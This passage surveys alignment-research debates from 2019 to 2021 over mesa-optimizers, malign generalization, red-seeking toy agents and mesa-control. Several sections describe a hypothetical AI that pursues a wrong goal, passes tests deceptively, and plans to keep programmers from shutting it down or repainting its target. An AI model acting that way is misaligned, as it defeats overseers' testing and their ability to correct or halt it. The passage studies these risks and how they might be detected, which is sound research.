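A made-up example shows why the change matters. Suppose a game lasts 30 moves, the next item of a scarce kind is always 10 moves away, and the next item of a plentiful kind is always 3 moves away. A training maze has 2 keys and 10 chests. An agent that aims to open chests fetches a key, opens a chest, and repeats, so it opens two chests, the most that two keys allow, in 10 + 3 + 10 + 3 = 26 moves. An agent that just goes to the nearest key collects both keys in 20 moves. It opens one chest by running into it on the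 way to the second key, and another the same way in the remaining 10 moves, so both agents earn the same reward.

A new maze has 10 keys and 2 chests. The agent that aims at chests opens two in 26 moves, as before. The agent that goes to the nearest key spends all 30 moves picking up the 10 keys, and opens a chest only if one happens to be in its way.

Barnett proposed testing such an agent in a maze much larger than any in training, to show that it was competent even though its goal was wrong. He also suggested writing two agents by hand, one that plays perfectly for keys and one that plays perfectly for chests, and checking which one the trained agent resembles.

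The game is meant to mirror human evolution, with keys corresponding to calories. Calories were scarce for our ancestors, and people still crave them now that food is plentiful, sometimes to the point of harming their ability to reproduce. A commenter added that the chests correspond to things like sunlight and company, which were abundant for our ancestors but are scarce for many people today, who miss them but put little effort into getting them.

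Another commenter thought the result would depend on how much of the maze the agent could see. If it sees the whole maze, it can easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, which works in both kinds of maze. If it sees only the five-by-five block of squares around it, it will probably learn to explore and take whatever it finds. In the new mazes it would keep picking up keys but still open any chest it came across. The game was only a thought experiment when Barnett wrote his December post, and researchers later trained agents on a version of it.

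### Barnett's two objections

Barnett's first objection to Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition was that it might not fit humans. Writers on inner alignment use humans as the standard example of a mesa-optimizer because evolution selected them for reproducing, yet they want many other things. But the definition requires a search guided by an explicitly represented objective, and Barnett thought that most human optimization is implicit.

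The key-seeking agent was his second objection. He supposed it was a feedforward network, which passes the board through a series of layers once and returns a move. It moves toward a key if one is in sight and otherwise follows the wall. It doesn't need anything like A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm that builds up possible routes and extends the most promising ones. It is not an optimizer under the definition, but it makes the same kind of mistake as the maze agent in Hubinger and colleagues that heads for red objects instead of doors.

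The wall-following rule describes what this network actually does, so it is a better model than one in which the network searches for ways to get more keys. An observer would naturally assume that the network was searching, and Barnett agreed that this would also be a good model of it.

He allowed that the network does make one selection. Its last layer produces a number for each of the four possible moves, and the network makes the move with the highest number. This could be called a search over four options, but an image classifier chooses "cat" over "dog" in the same way, so if this step counted, nearly every network would be an optimizer and the term would be useless. The numbers also come from applying the rule about walls and keys, not from checking each move against a stored objective.

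Nobody had looked inside such a network, and one that seems to follow a simple rule might be doing a short search spread over its layers. A commenter on Barnett's earlier post had already doubted that key-collecting would be enough evidence of mesa-optimization if the agent's policy was very simple. This doesn't weaken the second objection, because Barnett only needs a network that follows the rule to be possible, and any network that always goes to the nearest key will do badly in the new mazes, however it computes its moves.

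### Where "malign generalization" came from

Barnett proposed talking instead about malign generalization, meaning behavior so bad in new conditions that complete failure would be preferable. Mesa-optimizers might be especially prone to this, but they would be a special case.

He took the term from Hjalmar Wijk. In *Tabooing ‘Agent’ for Prosaic Alignment* (2019), Wijk tried to describe the alignment problem without relying on words like "agency", "goals" or "optimization". He pictured training as drawing models at random until one passes a test. The test can cover only a small fraction of the situations in which people will use the model. Outside that fraction, the model may fail benignly, by doing something random or stupid, or malignly, by generalizing competently but not in the way anyone wanted.

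Wijk credited the distinction to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In February 2018, Christiano had contrasted benign failures, in which a system performs poorly because it doesn't know how to handle a new situation, with malign ones, in which it stays competent but uses its intelligence for an unintended goal.

Christiano's version mentions both competence and a goal, Wijk's keeps only the competence, and Barnett's strict wording drops both. Barnett's wording just compares the behavior with complete failure, which gives odd results. If a dam's control program misreads a sensor and floods a town, this counts as malign generalization because it is worse than the program shutting down, even though it is an ordinary malfunction. The key-seeking network doesn't count, because collecting useless keys is no worse than standing still.

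Barnett clearly meant the network as a small-scale example of a worse problem. He also said that his proposal kept the older idea that capabilities can be robust while alignment is not. Shah, summarizing the post in the Alignment Newsletter of December 2019, described malign generalization as what happens when "capabilities generalize but the objective doesn't". Shah's wording fits the network much better, but it brings back the word "objective", which Barnett's own definition did not use.

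Wijk gave an admittedly contrived example in which it is hard to find any relevant goal. Engineers run simulations until they find a robot design that clears garbage dumps. They release the robot at a real dump, where it builds tiny self-replicating machines that eat the garbage and then the rest of the planet. The robot isn't generally intelligent, and its only skill is building these machines from what it finds in a dump.

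He suggested that if training favors simple models and tests them in a wide enough range of situations, most models that pass will internally maximize expected utility. In that case, avoiding malign generalization would mostly mean avoiding misaligned mesa-optimizers. Wijk had doubts about this hypothesis, partly because real agents have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. The key-seeking network isn't evidence against the hypothesis, though, because the network is trained on only one kind of maze.

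### How much theory to keep

Mikulik, who co-wrote the mesa-optimization paper and had separated its two claims, was sympathetic. He commented under Barnett's post that talk of mesa-optimization was too specific for the practical worry, and that the paper's analysis would have benefited from a broader view of what causes malign generalization. But he thought speaking only of malign generalization would be too limiting. Shah replied that if "mesa-optimizer" doesn't describe humans, it can't be the right way to think about agents, and that people should "retreat to malign generalization" while they look for a better one.

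Barnett argued that when you don't understand a phenomenon, you should describe what you observe, because a wrong model will lead you to wrong conclusions about why things happen. Mikulik accepted this but disagreed about how much theory was too much. He was willing to give up the claim that agents are optimizers, but he wanted to keep thinking about the danger in terms of goals, even before anyone could define a goal precisely. Humans fit this view, since they plainly want things other than reproductive success, regardless of how their brains work.

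The key-seeking network supports Mikulik here. If you know that it goes after keys, you can predict that it will waste time in a maze full of them and do fine in one with two keys and many chests, whereas if you know only that it generalizes malignly, you can just expect something bad in new mazes. Barnett relied on the same idea when he designed the test, because he had to guess what the agent would pursue before he could choose mazes that would reveal it.

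Barnett proposed redefining "mesa-optimizer" with the intentional stance. Mikulik agreed that this was easy to do, but he wanted a name for the gap between a system's goals and the criterion that selected it, without committing to a view of what goals are. He thought "inner alignment" was basically right, and suggested "inner alignment gap" and "inner objective gap" as alternatives. Shah liked "inner alignment" and didn't see why Mikulik found it not specific enough.

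### Shah's middle level

In the same thread, Shah set out three levels of worry, from most general to most specific: any bad generalization, generalization that makes it sensible to call the system goal-directed, and an explicit search with a world model and a utility function. Wijk's garbage robot belongs in the first level, and a network that stored a count of its keys and planned routes to increase it would belong in the third. The key-seeking network belongs in the second if it makes sense to say that it has the goal of getting keys.

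Shah wanted people to test their proposed solutions against the middle level. Ideally a solution would also handle the most general level, but he expected that most would not, and he didn't think this had to rule them out. If people accidentally worried about the wrong level, he preferred that it be the most general one. That mistake may waste effort, but worrying only about explicit search may lead someone to declare the key-seeking network safe.

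He stated the risk as the possibility that "the AI system's capabilities might generalize without its objective generalizing", with the objective defined by the intentional stance. This leaves open how much the network has to behave like something that wants keys. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter calls its policy of going to the nearest key "equivalent to a key-maximizer", which isn't quite true. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with five moves remaining. One key is two squares to its left, and three keys are to its right, at distances of three, four and five squares. A key-maximizer would go right and collect all three. The network goes left to the nearest key and then has too few moves to reach any of the others.

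A wall causes similar trouble. If the only way to a visible key is a long detour, a network that follows a rule of moving toward the key may get stuck. So the assumption that it wants keys predicts its behavior well when the number of keys changes, but badly when getting keys takes planning. Shah's description of the middle level doesn't specify how many such failures are too many.

In the newsletter, Shah strongly agreed with Barnett's post. He thought it very unlikely that most powerful AI systems would be optimizers in the 2019 sense. He said Barnett had written the post right after talking with him, so his agreement shouldn't count as independent evidence.

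### Do people search?

Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, was not convinced that humans fall outside the definition. He wrote that the 9/11 attackers must surely have searched through possible plans for ones that scored high on some objective. He asked for examples of people being highly dangerous without such a search. He also asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization, because he wasn't sure what Barnett was worried about.

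Barnett conceded part of the first point. He agreed that someone who lists everything they could do in a spreadsheet, writes down the costs and picks the cheapest option is explicitly optimizing, and that terrorist organizations may often deliberate this way. But he was talking about typical human action, such as walking around, looking for food, talking to others or working at a job. He claimed that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before it acts, so most of the effort goes into generating them with heuristics. He saw little reason to think it then compares them against an explicit objective.

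Wei Dai answered that even if immediate behavior comes mostly from heuristics, the selection stage is the most important part because it continually trains them. Barnett replied that whatever criterion guides this training still isn't explicit in his sense, because nobody could easily extract it. He predicted that extracting any consistent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult.

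The small number of alternatives doesn't help Barnett's case much, because the 2019 definition sets no minimum. A person who compares four plans and takes the best one has searched. His case therefore depends almost entirely on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented".

Shah's newsletter shows how awkward the strict reading is. In his summary of Barnett's post, Shah writes that humans would not qualify, since presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective. Elsewhere in the same issue, he says humans "should count as mesa optimizers". Both statements can be true if the concept ought to cover humans but the paper's wording excludes them. That is a reason to change the wording, but it isn't evidence that search is unimportant.

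Hubinger avoided the problem in his reply to Barnett. He suspected that every model that seriously worried him runs some kind of search, "at least to the same extent that humans do", though he was far from certain. If the standard is whatever humans do, then humans meet it automatically and the first objection fails. But this makes the standard vague, because nobody knows exactly what humans do. On AXRP in February 2021, he still described the trained model as itself trying to do some search.

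Wei Dai asked Barnett for a realistic case, but said that if Barnett only meant that nobody should rule out such cases yet, this was worth pointing out. Barnett admitted that he hadn't argued the point adequately, and put the chance that he would write a post with detailed examples at about 50%. He wrote it the next month, as *Malign generalization without internal search* (2020), using the example of a lunar lander that steers toward red ground.

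In the meantime he argued, on purely logical grounds, that a system can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimizer, because humans are dangerous and are not mesa-optimizers. This works only if humans are dangerous because of behavior that involves no explicit optimization, and Wei Dai's attackers suggest the opposite. A drunk driver is dangerous without planning anything, but that is incompetence, which Christiano would call a benign failure.

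### Three prisoners

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, illustrated this gap in the argument. He had first asked Barnett whether it matters that people optimize explicitly only some of the time, such as when they are trying to get out of debt. Barnett replied that people do this so rarely that treating them as if they had a utility function leads to predictable errors. He imagined evolution trying to keep humans aligned with genetic fitness, and thought its plan would break down rather easily if it modeled them as maximizing something.

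Byrnes then asked Barnett to imagine designing a prison for three people. Alice is obsessed with escaping and does everything, including eating and sleeping, only to help her get out. Carol would walk out if she found an open door, but escape isn't one of her goals, and she spends her days reading, working and socializing. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day. He spends a total of about half an hour picking up useful information, such as what the guards do, and half an hour before bed thinking hard about how to break out.

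In psychological terms Bob is much more like Carol, since they do the same things for the same reasons 96% of the time. A prison designer should group him with Alice. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which is 90% reliable. Carol gets out only if all five happen to fail together, and the chance of that is

$$0.1^5 = 0.00001,$$

so the prison holds her with 99.999% certainty. This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Alice and Bob would each look for a way to make all five fail at once, so the calculation doesn't apply to them. Alice would find a good plan sooner than Bob, but the difference between them is one of degree.

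Byrnes concluded that we should ask whether explicit optimization for a bad goal explains more than a negligible part of a system's behavior, not whether it explains all of it. This defeats Barnett's logical argument. Even if humans spend nearly all their time following habits, a little planning may be what makes them dangerous. Bob's objective is also fairly explicit while he is planning, since he could tell you what it is.

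The key-seeking network is more like Carol. It takes a key in plain sight, as she would walk through an open door, but it would not work out how to get past five locked doors to reach one. Barnett's second objection therefore shows that a network can pursue the wrong goal without searching, but not that such a network could be dangerous, which is what Wei Dai had asked about.

### How a definition steers solutions

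Shah didn't think that Byrnes and Barnett really disagreed. He replied that the argument for risk doesn't depend on how "mesa-optimizer" is defined. Barnett wanted to widen the term to include systems like Bob, and Byrnes was arguing that such systems are dangerous. The definition still matters because people choose solutions to fit it. Shah's example was the plan to use interpretability tools to read off a network's mesa-objective, which he thought wouldn't work on Bob.

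Shah is only partly right about Bob. A tool designed to find a single objective behind everything Bob does would mostly find reading and conversation, but one that could detect planning whenever it occurred might find it in the half hour before bed. The key-seeking network never plans, so Shah's point is much stronger there. The tool would find no stored objective, and anyone who took this as a sign of safety would be wrong about how the network behaves in a maze full of keys.

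Shah doubted the plan for a broader reason. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that he was generally skeptical that an intelligent agent would have separate parts for planning and reward. If the two are mixed together, there is no separate reward part for a tool to read.

*Tabooing 'Agent' for Prosaic Alignment* contains the best case for studying explicit optimizers anyway. Wijk argued that it would be good news if general training produced expected utility maximizers, because they are easier to predict than other minds. You would "just" need to find out whether you agreed with the system's goal, and could then more or less trust the system to generalize. One commenter called this too optimistic, and Wijk agreed that he had drastically oversimplified. Another pointed out that you would still have to read the goal off the network's internal representation, which doesn't look much easier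 than understanding the network itself. A system with goals might also have a reason to deceive the people examining it.

Some approaches don't depend on finding a stored objective. One is adversarial training, which Christiano discussed as a way to prevent malign failures, as distinct from benign ones. An adversary, which may be another model, searches for inputs that make the system fail badly, and the developers add those inputs to the training. For the key-seeking network, an adversary that varied the maze's contents would soon try many keys and few chests. Training on such mazes would reward a network for going to chests.

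Christiano also argued that a malign failure has to use parts of the model that were active in training, because only training could have made them competent. Researchers might therefore find the source of the failure by watching the model handle ordinary training data. The part of the network that steers toward keys is active in every training game, so studying what makes it turn could reveal that it responds to keys and mostly ignores chests, even though no objective is written down anywhere. Christiano thought this approach was more promising for malign failures than for benign ones. He did not claim that any of these methods was ready, and he warned that however hard an adversary tests a system, it will probably miss some of the ways the system can fail.

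## The red-seeking lunar lander: can an agent without search be dangerous?

Wei Dai had asked Barnett for a realistic case of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer, and Hubinger suspected that every model that seriously worried him did some kind of search. In January 2020 Barnett answered both with a design for an agent that doesn't search, a toy example of it, and an argument that the same design could become very capable. The toy example, a lunar lander that steers toward red ground, is a thought experiment, since Barnett wrote the lander's rules himself and trained nothing. Examples in trained agents came in 2021, when Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey's *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reported agents that kept their abilities in new conditions but pursued the wrong objective.

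### The switch-case agent

Barnett's agent repeats four steps:

1. It takes an observation from its sensors.
2. It uses the observation to put its situation into one of a fixed number of classes.
3. It looks up the routine stored for that class.
4. It runs the routine and goes back to step 1.

Programmers call an instruction that picks a routine this way a switch statement, and each class is a case. The agent never compares one action with another, so it isn't an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the word. It can still do harm if it misclassifies a situation, because it will then run a routine that suits a different one, perhaps very skilfully. Barnett compared this to a person who makes a terrible mistake because he is confident of something false.

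The lander comes from OpenAI's Gym, a collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. In this one, an agent fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down on a landing pad. Barnett imagined one change, which is that the pad is always red during training and the agent can see the color. What really makes a patch of ground a landing pad is that it lies between two flags, and the agent still earns its reward by landing there. But it could pick up on the color instead of the flags, and Barnett supposed that it does. He wrote down what its rules might look like:

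| Where the red ground is | Left thruster | Right thruster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

The stronger thruster pushes the craft toward the red ground. Once the red is directly below, both thrusters ease off and the craft sinks onto it. A working lander would need more cases, such as ones for its speed and tilt, but it would be the same kind of agent.

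Suppose that on the real moon the pad is blue and a nearby crater is red. The lander steers competently to the crater instead of the pad. Barnett called this catastrophic, but for readers who thought the word too strong for a safe landing in the wrong place, he offered another version, in which a lunar vehicle drives into the red crater when it would have done better to sit still, confused, and wait for instructions. The vehicle fits Barnett's definition of malign generalization better than the key-seeking network does, because in the vehicle's case complete failure would be preferable.

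Barnett warned that calling the lander mistaken about where the pad is, though natural, is only a way of talking. The lander locates the red ground correctly, and you could just as well say that it wants something we don't want. The choice of words matters because people expect mistakes to go away as a system learns more about the world, and a more accurate map of the moon would only help this lander find red ground sooner. One commenter was more skeptical, arguing that if "right goal, wrong belief" and "wrong goal, right belief" fit the behavior equally well, the lander may have neither goals nor beliefs. Both descriptions would then credit it with dispositions it lacks, though the commenter had no better description to offer.

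### Capabilities and objectives

*2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) had already provided a vocabulary for this kind of failure. People usually treat robustness as a single quantity, how well a system keeps scoring on the base objective in new conditions. Mikulik proposed two quantities, one for whether the system's capabilities carry over and one for whether its objective does. He and three co-authors had used this idea while writing the mesa-optimization paper but had found no place for it there.

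Like the agent in the maze with red doors, a lander can fail in either way. One that has never seen blue ground may tumble, while Barnett's lander flies to the crater. If the score counts landings on the pad, both get zero, but only the tumbling lander has lost its capabilities.

More robustness therefore isn't always good, since better steering would make Barnett's lander reach the crater more reliably. Mikulik thought that competent pursuit of the wrong objective was generally the more dangerous failure, because a sufficiently capable agent might hinder people who try to shut it down. He added that the agent's capabilities would have to extend to situations in which people are trying to do that. The lander's capabilities don't, because none of its three cases concerns being switched off. The example shows an objective failing to carry over while a small capability survives, but whether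 the same can happen with a large capability needs a separate argument.

It is also hard to place a system on the two scales, and Mikulik acknowledged that there was no obvious way to measure either. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggested inferring a reward function from the system's behavior in new conditions, then counting the training steps a new system needs to do equally well by that function. For the red-seeking lander, the inferred function would reward reaching red ground, and the number of steps would indicate how skilled the lander is at getting there. The method doesn't require a stored objective, so it works for an agent that doesn't search.

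Inferring a reward from behavior requires assuming how competent the behavior is. Suppose a lander always comes down ten meters to the left of the pad. It may be aiming badly at the pad, or aiming perfectly at a spot ten meters to the left. Another commenter, who had worked on robot planning, pointed out that planners often fail in new places because the problem is too hard for their search. If you assume such a planner is doing its best, you will infer a different reward from the one its programmers gave it. The commenter still thought the distinction between failures of capability and failures of objective was useful, because people often have other information and can run experiments. For instance, you could give the lander better sensors and see whether it gets closer to the pad. The commenter also thought the distinction worth keeping because failures of capability should become rarer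 as systems grow, while failures of objective may get worse.

### Adding powerful subroutines

Barnett expected readers to object that only very simple agents work like his lander, and that anything able to cause a real catastrophe would have to search. He answered by keeping the outer loop and strengthening the routines it calls. A routine might prove a theorem or compute the fastest route to Paris instead of setting two thrusters. Since the routines can be arbitrarily complex, he saw no fundamental barrier to the agent becoming highly competent. Some routines could even run powerful searches, which would remove the advantage of agents that search. The outer loop could still misidentify its situation and call the wrong routine.

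Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, asked whether computing the fastest route to Paris doesn't involve search. He thought the example would work only if no routine searched over actions and the routines, called in their usual order, didn't add up to a search. Such an agent is possible in principle, for example as a large enough lookup table, but he doubted it could compete with agents that search at least as much as people do. Human evolution could have produced bundles of heuristics but produced creatures that search.

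Kokotajlo reread the post, noticed that Barnett allowed searching routines, and asked whether this undermined the argument. He described an agent that cries and flails about if it is in pain, moves forward and grins if an attractive mate is straight ahead, and otherwise searches over its actions for the one it expects to give it the most grandchildren. He wrote that, for discussing optimizers, this agent is hardly different from one that always searches this way.

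Barnett replied that his example does use search, but that the misaligned part is the outer loop that calls the search as a subroutine, not the search itself. The example is therefore a counterexample to the view that inner alignment fails only when an internal search has the wrong objective. Kokotajlo withdrew his comment, explaining that he had thought Barnett meant agents with no internal search at all.

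Barnett seems right about where the fault lies. The lander could have a routine that compares many paths to any coordinates it receives and picks the one that uses the least fuel, and the outer loop could pass it the coordinates of the nearest red ground. A researcher who examined the routine would find that it aims to reach the given point on little fuel, which is what the programmers want from it, and would learn nothing about the crater. In a later discussion, another participant contrasted an AI that sets its own subgoals and hands them to A*, the pathfinding algorithm, with an AI that consists only of A* and a goal. For the AI that sets its own subgoals, most of the alignment work concerns the part that sets them, and pointing the search at a different target may not help.

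But Barnett's answer has a weakness, because the only version of the lander that might be very dangerous contains a search. Kokotajlo's retraction didn't remove this difficulty. If his three-case agent ever takes over a laboratory, it will do so through the planning in its third case, even if another part of the agent is to blame. An agent that relies on searching subroutines works as an answer to Wei Dai only if "mesa-optimizer" means an agent whose outermost layer is a search.

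### A switch between objectives

Hubinger didn't accept even the claim about where the fault lies. Barnett seemed to him to be describing "just optimization where the objective is determined by a switch statement", which fits neatly into the mesa-optimization paper's framework. He accepted the lander and the maze agent as simple examples of what looks like capabilities carrying over without the objective. But he doubted that such agents could have capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk without optimization, though he said he remained quite uncertain.

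Barnett asked how a switch statement could determine an objective. Suppose someone tells a person to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. You could write an objective for this person:

$$U(\text{plan})=\begin{cases}\text{chance that the plan leads to being a doctor} & \text{if heads}\\ \text{chance that the plan leads to being a lawyer} & \text{if tails.}\end{cases}$$

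Barnett found this unnatural and preferred to call the person a switch-case agent. One can always rationalize an objective for an agent, as Shah had shown with the twitching robot. Barnett cared about which description helps people prevent failures. He thought an interpretability method that assumes a well-defined objective and a search for ways to achieve it would fail on his examples, especially if the if-statements were nested and repeated inside more complicated loops.

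Hubinger replied that objectives with separate pieces are reasonable and natural. He saw no reason to expect an objective to vary smoothly, and he didn't think a switch statement was hard to read. In his view, anyone who understands the simple, fixed rules that choose between the pieces has a good grasp of what the agent is trying to achieve. He added that most of the difficult work still happens in the optimization.

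Hubinger was more worried about a feedback loop in which an agent's planning could change its objective, and the new objective would then shape its next plans. A woman might study law to please her parents, come to care about her clients, and then arrange her life around them in ways that change what she cares about again. Hubinger thought that people seem to work like this, so AI systems might as well. If the switch statements themselves depend on the agent's optimization, perhaps through many layers, it could be very hard to separate what the agent wants from how it pursues it. Even then, he said, the robust capabilities would come from search. He was still unsure whether interpretability would work for mesa-optimizers, but Barnett's agent wasn't one of his reasons for doubt.

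Barnett replied with the example of a calculator. You can describe a calculator as maximizing the probability of producing certain outputs, and specify those outputs by copying out its source code. This description is true but adds nothing to the code. Similarly, an objective with enough special cases explains no more about what happens inside an agent than the agent's code does.

The coin example fits Hubinger's description better. If the coin lands heads and the nearest medical school closes, the person will look for another one. The objective "become a doctor" predicts this, although no instruction mentioned closures. A calculator with a broken key doesn't look for another way to add, so the objective predicts nothing beyond the code. The lander falls somewhere between the person and the calculator. "It goes to red ground" predicts what it will do when the red patch moves, but if a thruster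 fails, the lander keeps applying the same percentages and drifts off course.

Hubinger was also thinking of a switch statement with a few fixed cases, while Barnett was thinking of nested ones. If the outer loop checks 20 yes-or-no conditions and each combination has its own routine, there are 2²⁰ cases, just over a million. A person could read the lander's three rules in a minute, but couldn't read a million. If the cases follow a pattern, someone may be able to summarize them, which would make Hubinger's suggestion practical again. If they don't, the agent is harder to read, but it also probably won't act sensibly in situations that its designers or training didn't cover, which makes it less of a threat.

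### How far heuristics can go

Hubinger's main point was about competence, and neither side had much evidence on it. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of the 2019 paper about which tasks call for optimizers, contrasts tic-tac-toe with human survival in the savanna. A few simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so an optimizer has no advantage there, but surviving in the savanna did seem to benefit from one. The lander with the failed thruster shows why an optimizer might help. Its table was written for two thrusters, whereas a planner with the information that one has failed can search for a path that needs only the other.

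Game-playing programs are a possible counterexample. AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five both did well in fairly complex games, although their designers had built no explicit search into them. A participant who brought them up in a related discussion doubted that the networks had learned to search internally but admitted that they might have, and nobody knew whether they had. In another thread, someone suggested that machine learning is itself a realistic task that seems hard to do without search. Someone replied that people and systems trained to learn both learn reasonably well without it, depending on how loosely you use the word "search".

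One of Barnett's commenters pointed out that a single ant may follow rules without searching, while the behavior of many ants together amounts to a search. The ants sometimes go into a death spiral, a failure that is hard to predict from their basic pattern of behavior. The commenter regarded this as a borderline case and thought the failure could occur without any internal search.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a later post, expects something in between, and advises researchers to look for a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities rather than a clean tree search. It gives the analogy of a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who probably relies on heuristics from years of play rather than a sophisticated search. She would still beat a beginner who had ten minutes to think. So heuristics can produce great competence, at least in a game practiced for years under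 the same rules.

Shah, summarizing Barnett's post for the Alignment Newsletter, generally agreed that a powerful agent could be "following heuristics" rather than "doing search", but noted that the post hadn't convinced people with different intuitions. Their reaction was reasonable, because Barnett showed that his design has no fundamental limit on competence, and Hubinger and Kokotajlo had never claimed one. They doubted that agents without search could be competitive in practice, and a hand-written lander isn't evidence about that.

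### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski distinguished two things that people call optimization: selection, which means looking through options and keeping a good one, and control, which means steering toward something while acting in the world, as a thermostat does. A controller need not represent its target, so an observer may have to infer it. Demski thought that the mesa-optimization paper had restricted "optimization" to selection and that both meanings were worth keeping. A co-author of that paper endorsed the distinction but preferred to treat selection and control as two ways of analyzing a system, not two types of system.

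In August 2020 Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher is a trained model that uses internal search to pursue an objective, so it matches the 2019 paper's definition of a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-controller steers toward an objective but may do so with simple heuristics, as a thermostat does. Barnett's lander would be a mesa-controller if training produced it.

He initially thought that mesa-controllers may not be a huge concern, because they don't plan strategically with a model of the world as searchers do. A searcher might model the world, the people in it and the process that is supposed to align it, and use that model to manipulate them. *Deceptive Alignment*, another part of the 2019 paper, explains why it might do this. Programmers can shut a system down if it performs badly, or decide not to deploy it. Either would reduce the system's influence on the future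 and so would probably rank low by its own objective, so it might plan how to keep the programmers from doing either.

The lander can't deceive its testers. It goes to red ground during a test just as it does on the moon, so a single test with a blue pad and a red rock would expose it. A deceptive system would land on the blue pad during the test and go to the crater afterwards. To arrive at that strategy by planning, it has to predict what people will do if it reveals its preference and if it doesn't.

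But Demski had a counterexample to his own reassurance. Researchers had trained networks by reinforcement learning and then frozen their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks still improved at a new task, apparently because their internal activity was now doing the learning. Demski found this more worrying than a collection of thermostat-like heuristics, because a learning algorithm can adapt to new situations and come up with clever behavior that nobody trained. The researchers also suggested that the inner learner might use a model of the world even though the algorithm that trained it didn't, which would make it somewhat more like the manipulative searcher.

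Shah thought this was almost no evidence of search. As far as he could tell from skimming the paper, the tasks were bandit problems, in which an agent must find the best of several options with unknown odds, like a row of slot machines. A trained agent tries the machines and then stays with the one that pays best. This shows only that its actions depend on what it has observed, just as a Pong-playing program responds to the ball's position.

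An agent playing two slot machines can follow a strategy simple enough to write as a switch statement. After one pull of each, it keeps playing the left machine if only the left one paid, keeps playing the right machine if only the right one paid, and otherwise chooses either. It does better on later pulls than on earlier ones without searching or modeling anything. Demski accepted much of this and changed his post to say that there was only a small amount of evidence. He still thought inner alignment problems were more likely than he had before, because he saw a spectrum from reacting to observations to learning in general, and no reason to expect AI to stop moving along it. The further a system moves along that spectrum, the less its training data constrains its behavior, which leaves more room for it to pursue something unintended. Another commenter objected to the comparison with thermostats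 for the opposite reason, writing that most reinforcement learning algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model and that Demski was underestimating "deep thermostats".

### Does deception need search?

By 2021 Demski had come to think that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require search. He argues in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* that equally effective mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers are equally concerning, because their consequences are the same. If controllers turn out to be less dangerous, they are an easier case of the same problem, which is no reason to exclude them from the definition.

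He also doubted that anyone could say where search stops, and listed six kinds of strategy with no clear boundaries between them. A lander's braking can illustrate all six. Suppose the craft is 100 meters up, falling at 20 meters per second, and needs a steady deceleration that brings it to rest just as it reaches the ground.

| Kind of strategy | How the lander settles on its braking |
| --- | --- |
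| Brute-force search | Simulates every available setting and keeps the one with the softest landing |
| Heuristic search | Simulates only settings close to ones that worked before |
| Binary search | Tries 1 m/s² (hits the ground at 14 m/s), then 4 (stops 50 m up), then 2.5 (stops 20 m up), and closes in on 2 |
| Direct calculation | Squares the speed and divides by twice the height: 400 ÷ 200 = 2 |
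| Decision tree | Asks whether it is high or low and fast or slow, and uses the setting for that branch |
| Lookup table | Finds the stored entry for 100 m and 20 m/s |

With a good enough table or tree, all six landers brake at or close to 2 m/s², and all six land in the red crater if they are above it. The 2019 definition presumably draws a line somewhere around the third row, but the danger is the same on both sides of it. Demski proposed including every row.

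This argument depends on the strategies being equally effective, which Hubinger doubted. The lookup table gives no output for a height it doesn't list, while the calculation works at any height. So the calculation is the more interesting case for the dispute, because it generalizes well without comparing options.

Demski thought that strategies of this sort could support deception too. The braking formula combines a target, being at rest at the ground, with knowledge of how things fall. A system that keeps its goal separate from its knowledge like this can score better in training by learning more about the world, including its training, while its goal stays wrong. It could then cooperate to protect that goal. Hubinger's first condition for deceptive alignment is an inner optimizer, by which he means a system that searches. The others are that its objective differs from the training objective,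 that it cares about what happens beyond the current round of training, that it understands the training process, and that it cooperates to preserve its values. Demski noted that you can replace the searching optimizer with something broader and keep the other conditions.

That makes deception without search conceivable, but it would be harder than braking. Physics supplies a formula for stopping a falling craft, but no formula predicts how engineers will respond to a test result. It is hard to see how a system could plan around them in an unfamiliar situation without considering at least a few alternatives. A learned habit of behaving well whenever someone seems to be watching is easier to imagine. A lander with that habit would pass the test and fail on the moon, but only if the test triggered the habit.

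Ngo asked whether "mesa-controller" just means "capable" if any effective strategy counts as mesa-control. He preferred to talk about competent policies, some of which search or learn. Demski agreed to narrow the term by excluding systems that are completely myopic, which roughly means they care only about the answer they are giving now. A question-answering system of this kind might be highly competent and give bad answers, but it wouldn't be steering the world in any particular direction. Demski said he wasn't sure how to define complete myopia.

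He also suggested that a stored objective might matter whether or not the system searches, because a system that has learned one bad behavior is unlikely to learn another that serves the same end unless it has compressed its strategies into a goal. The table-driven lander flies to the red crater, but if someone paints the crater grey and the pad red, it flies to the pad. A lander that represented "reach that crater" as its goal, and understood that people might repaint the crater, might try to keep them away from it.

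## Two definitions from 2020: behavior alone, or a way of thinking that comes in degrees

Demski came to think that a lander that looks up the right braking is as worrying as one that searches for it, if both fly equally well. In June 2020, Adam Shimi had already made the stronger claim that a system's internals matter to whether it is goal-directed only as evidence of what it will do. Three months later, in *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo (2020) argued nearly the opposite, that goal-directedness is a way of thinking that systems can have to a greater or lesser degree. Neither account requires an explicitly stored objective, as the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer does.

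### Shimi's argument from prediction

Shimi was one of four researchers trying to turn intuitions about goal-directedness into a formal definition. Shimi, Collman and colleagues collected early posts from this work in *Toying With Goal-Directedness* and described them as not fully polished and closer to each author's own ideas than to a consensus.

He started from two questions that Shah had raised: whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed, and whether making it less goal-directed would make it safer. The first is partly about competitiveness, meaning whether a system without goals could do its job as well as a system with them. His argument runs roughly like this:

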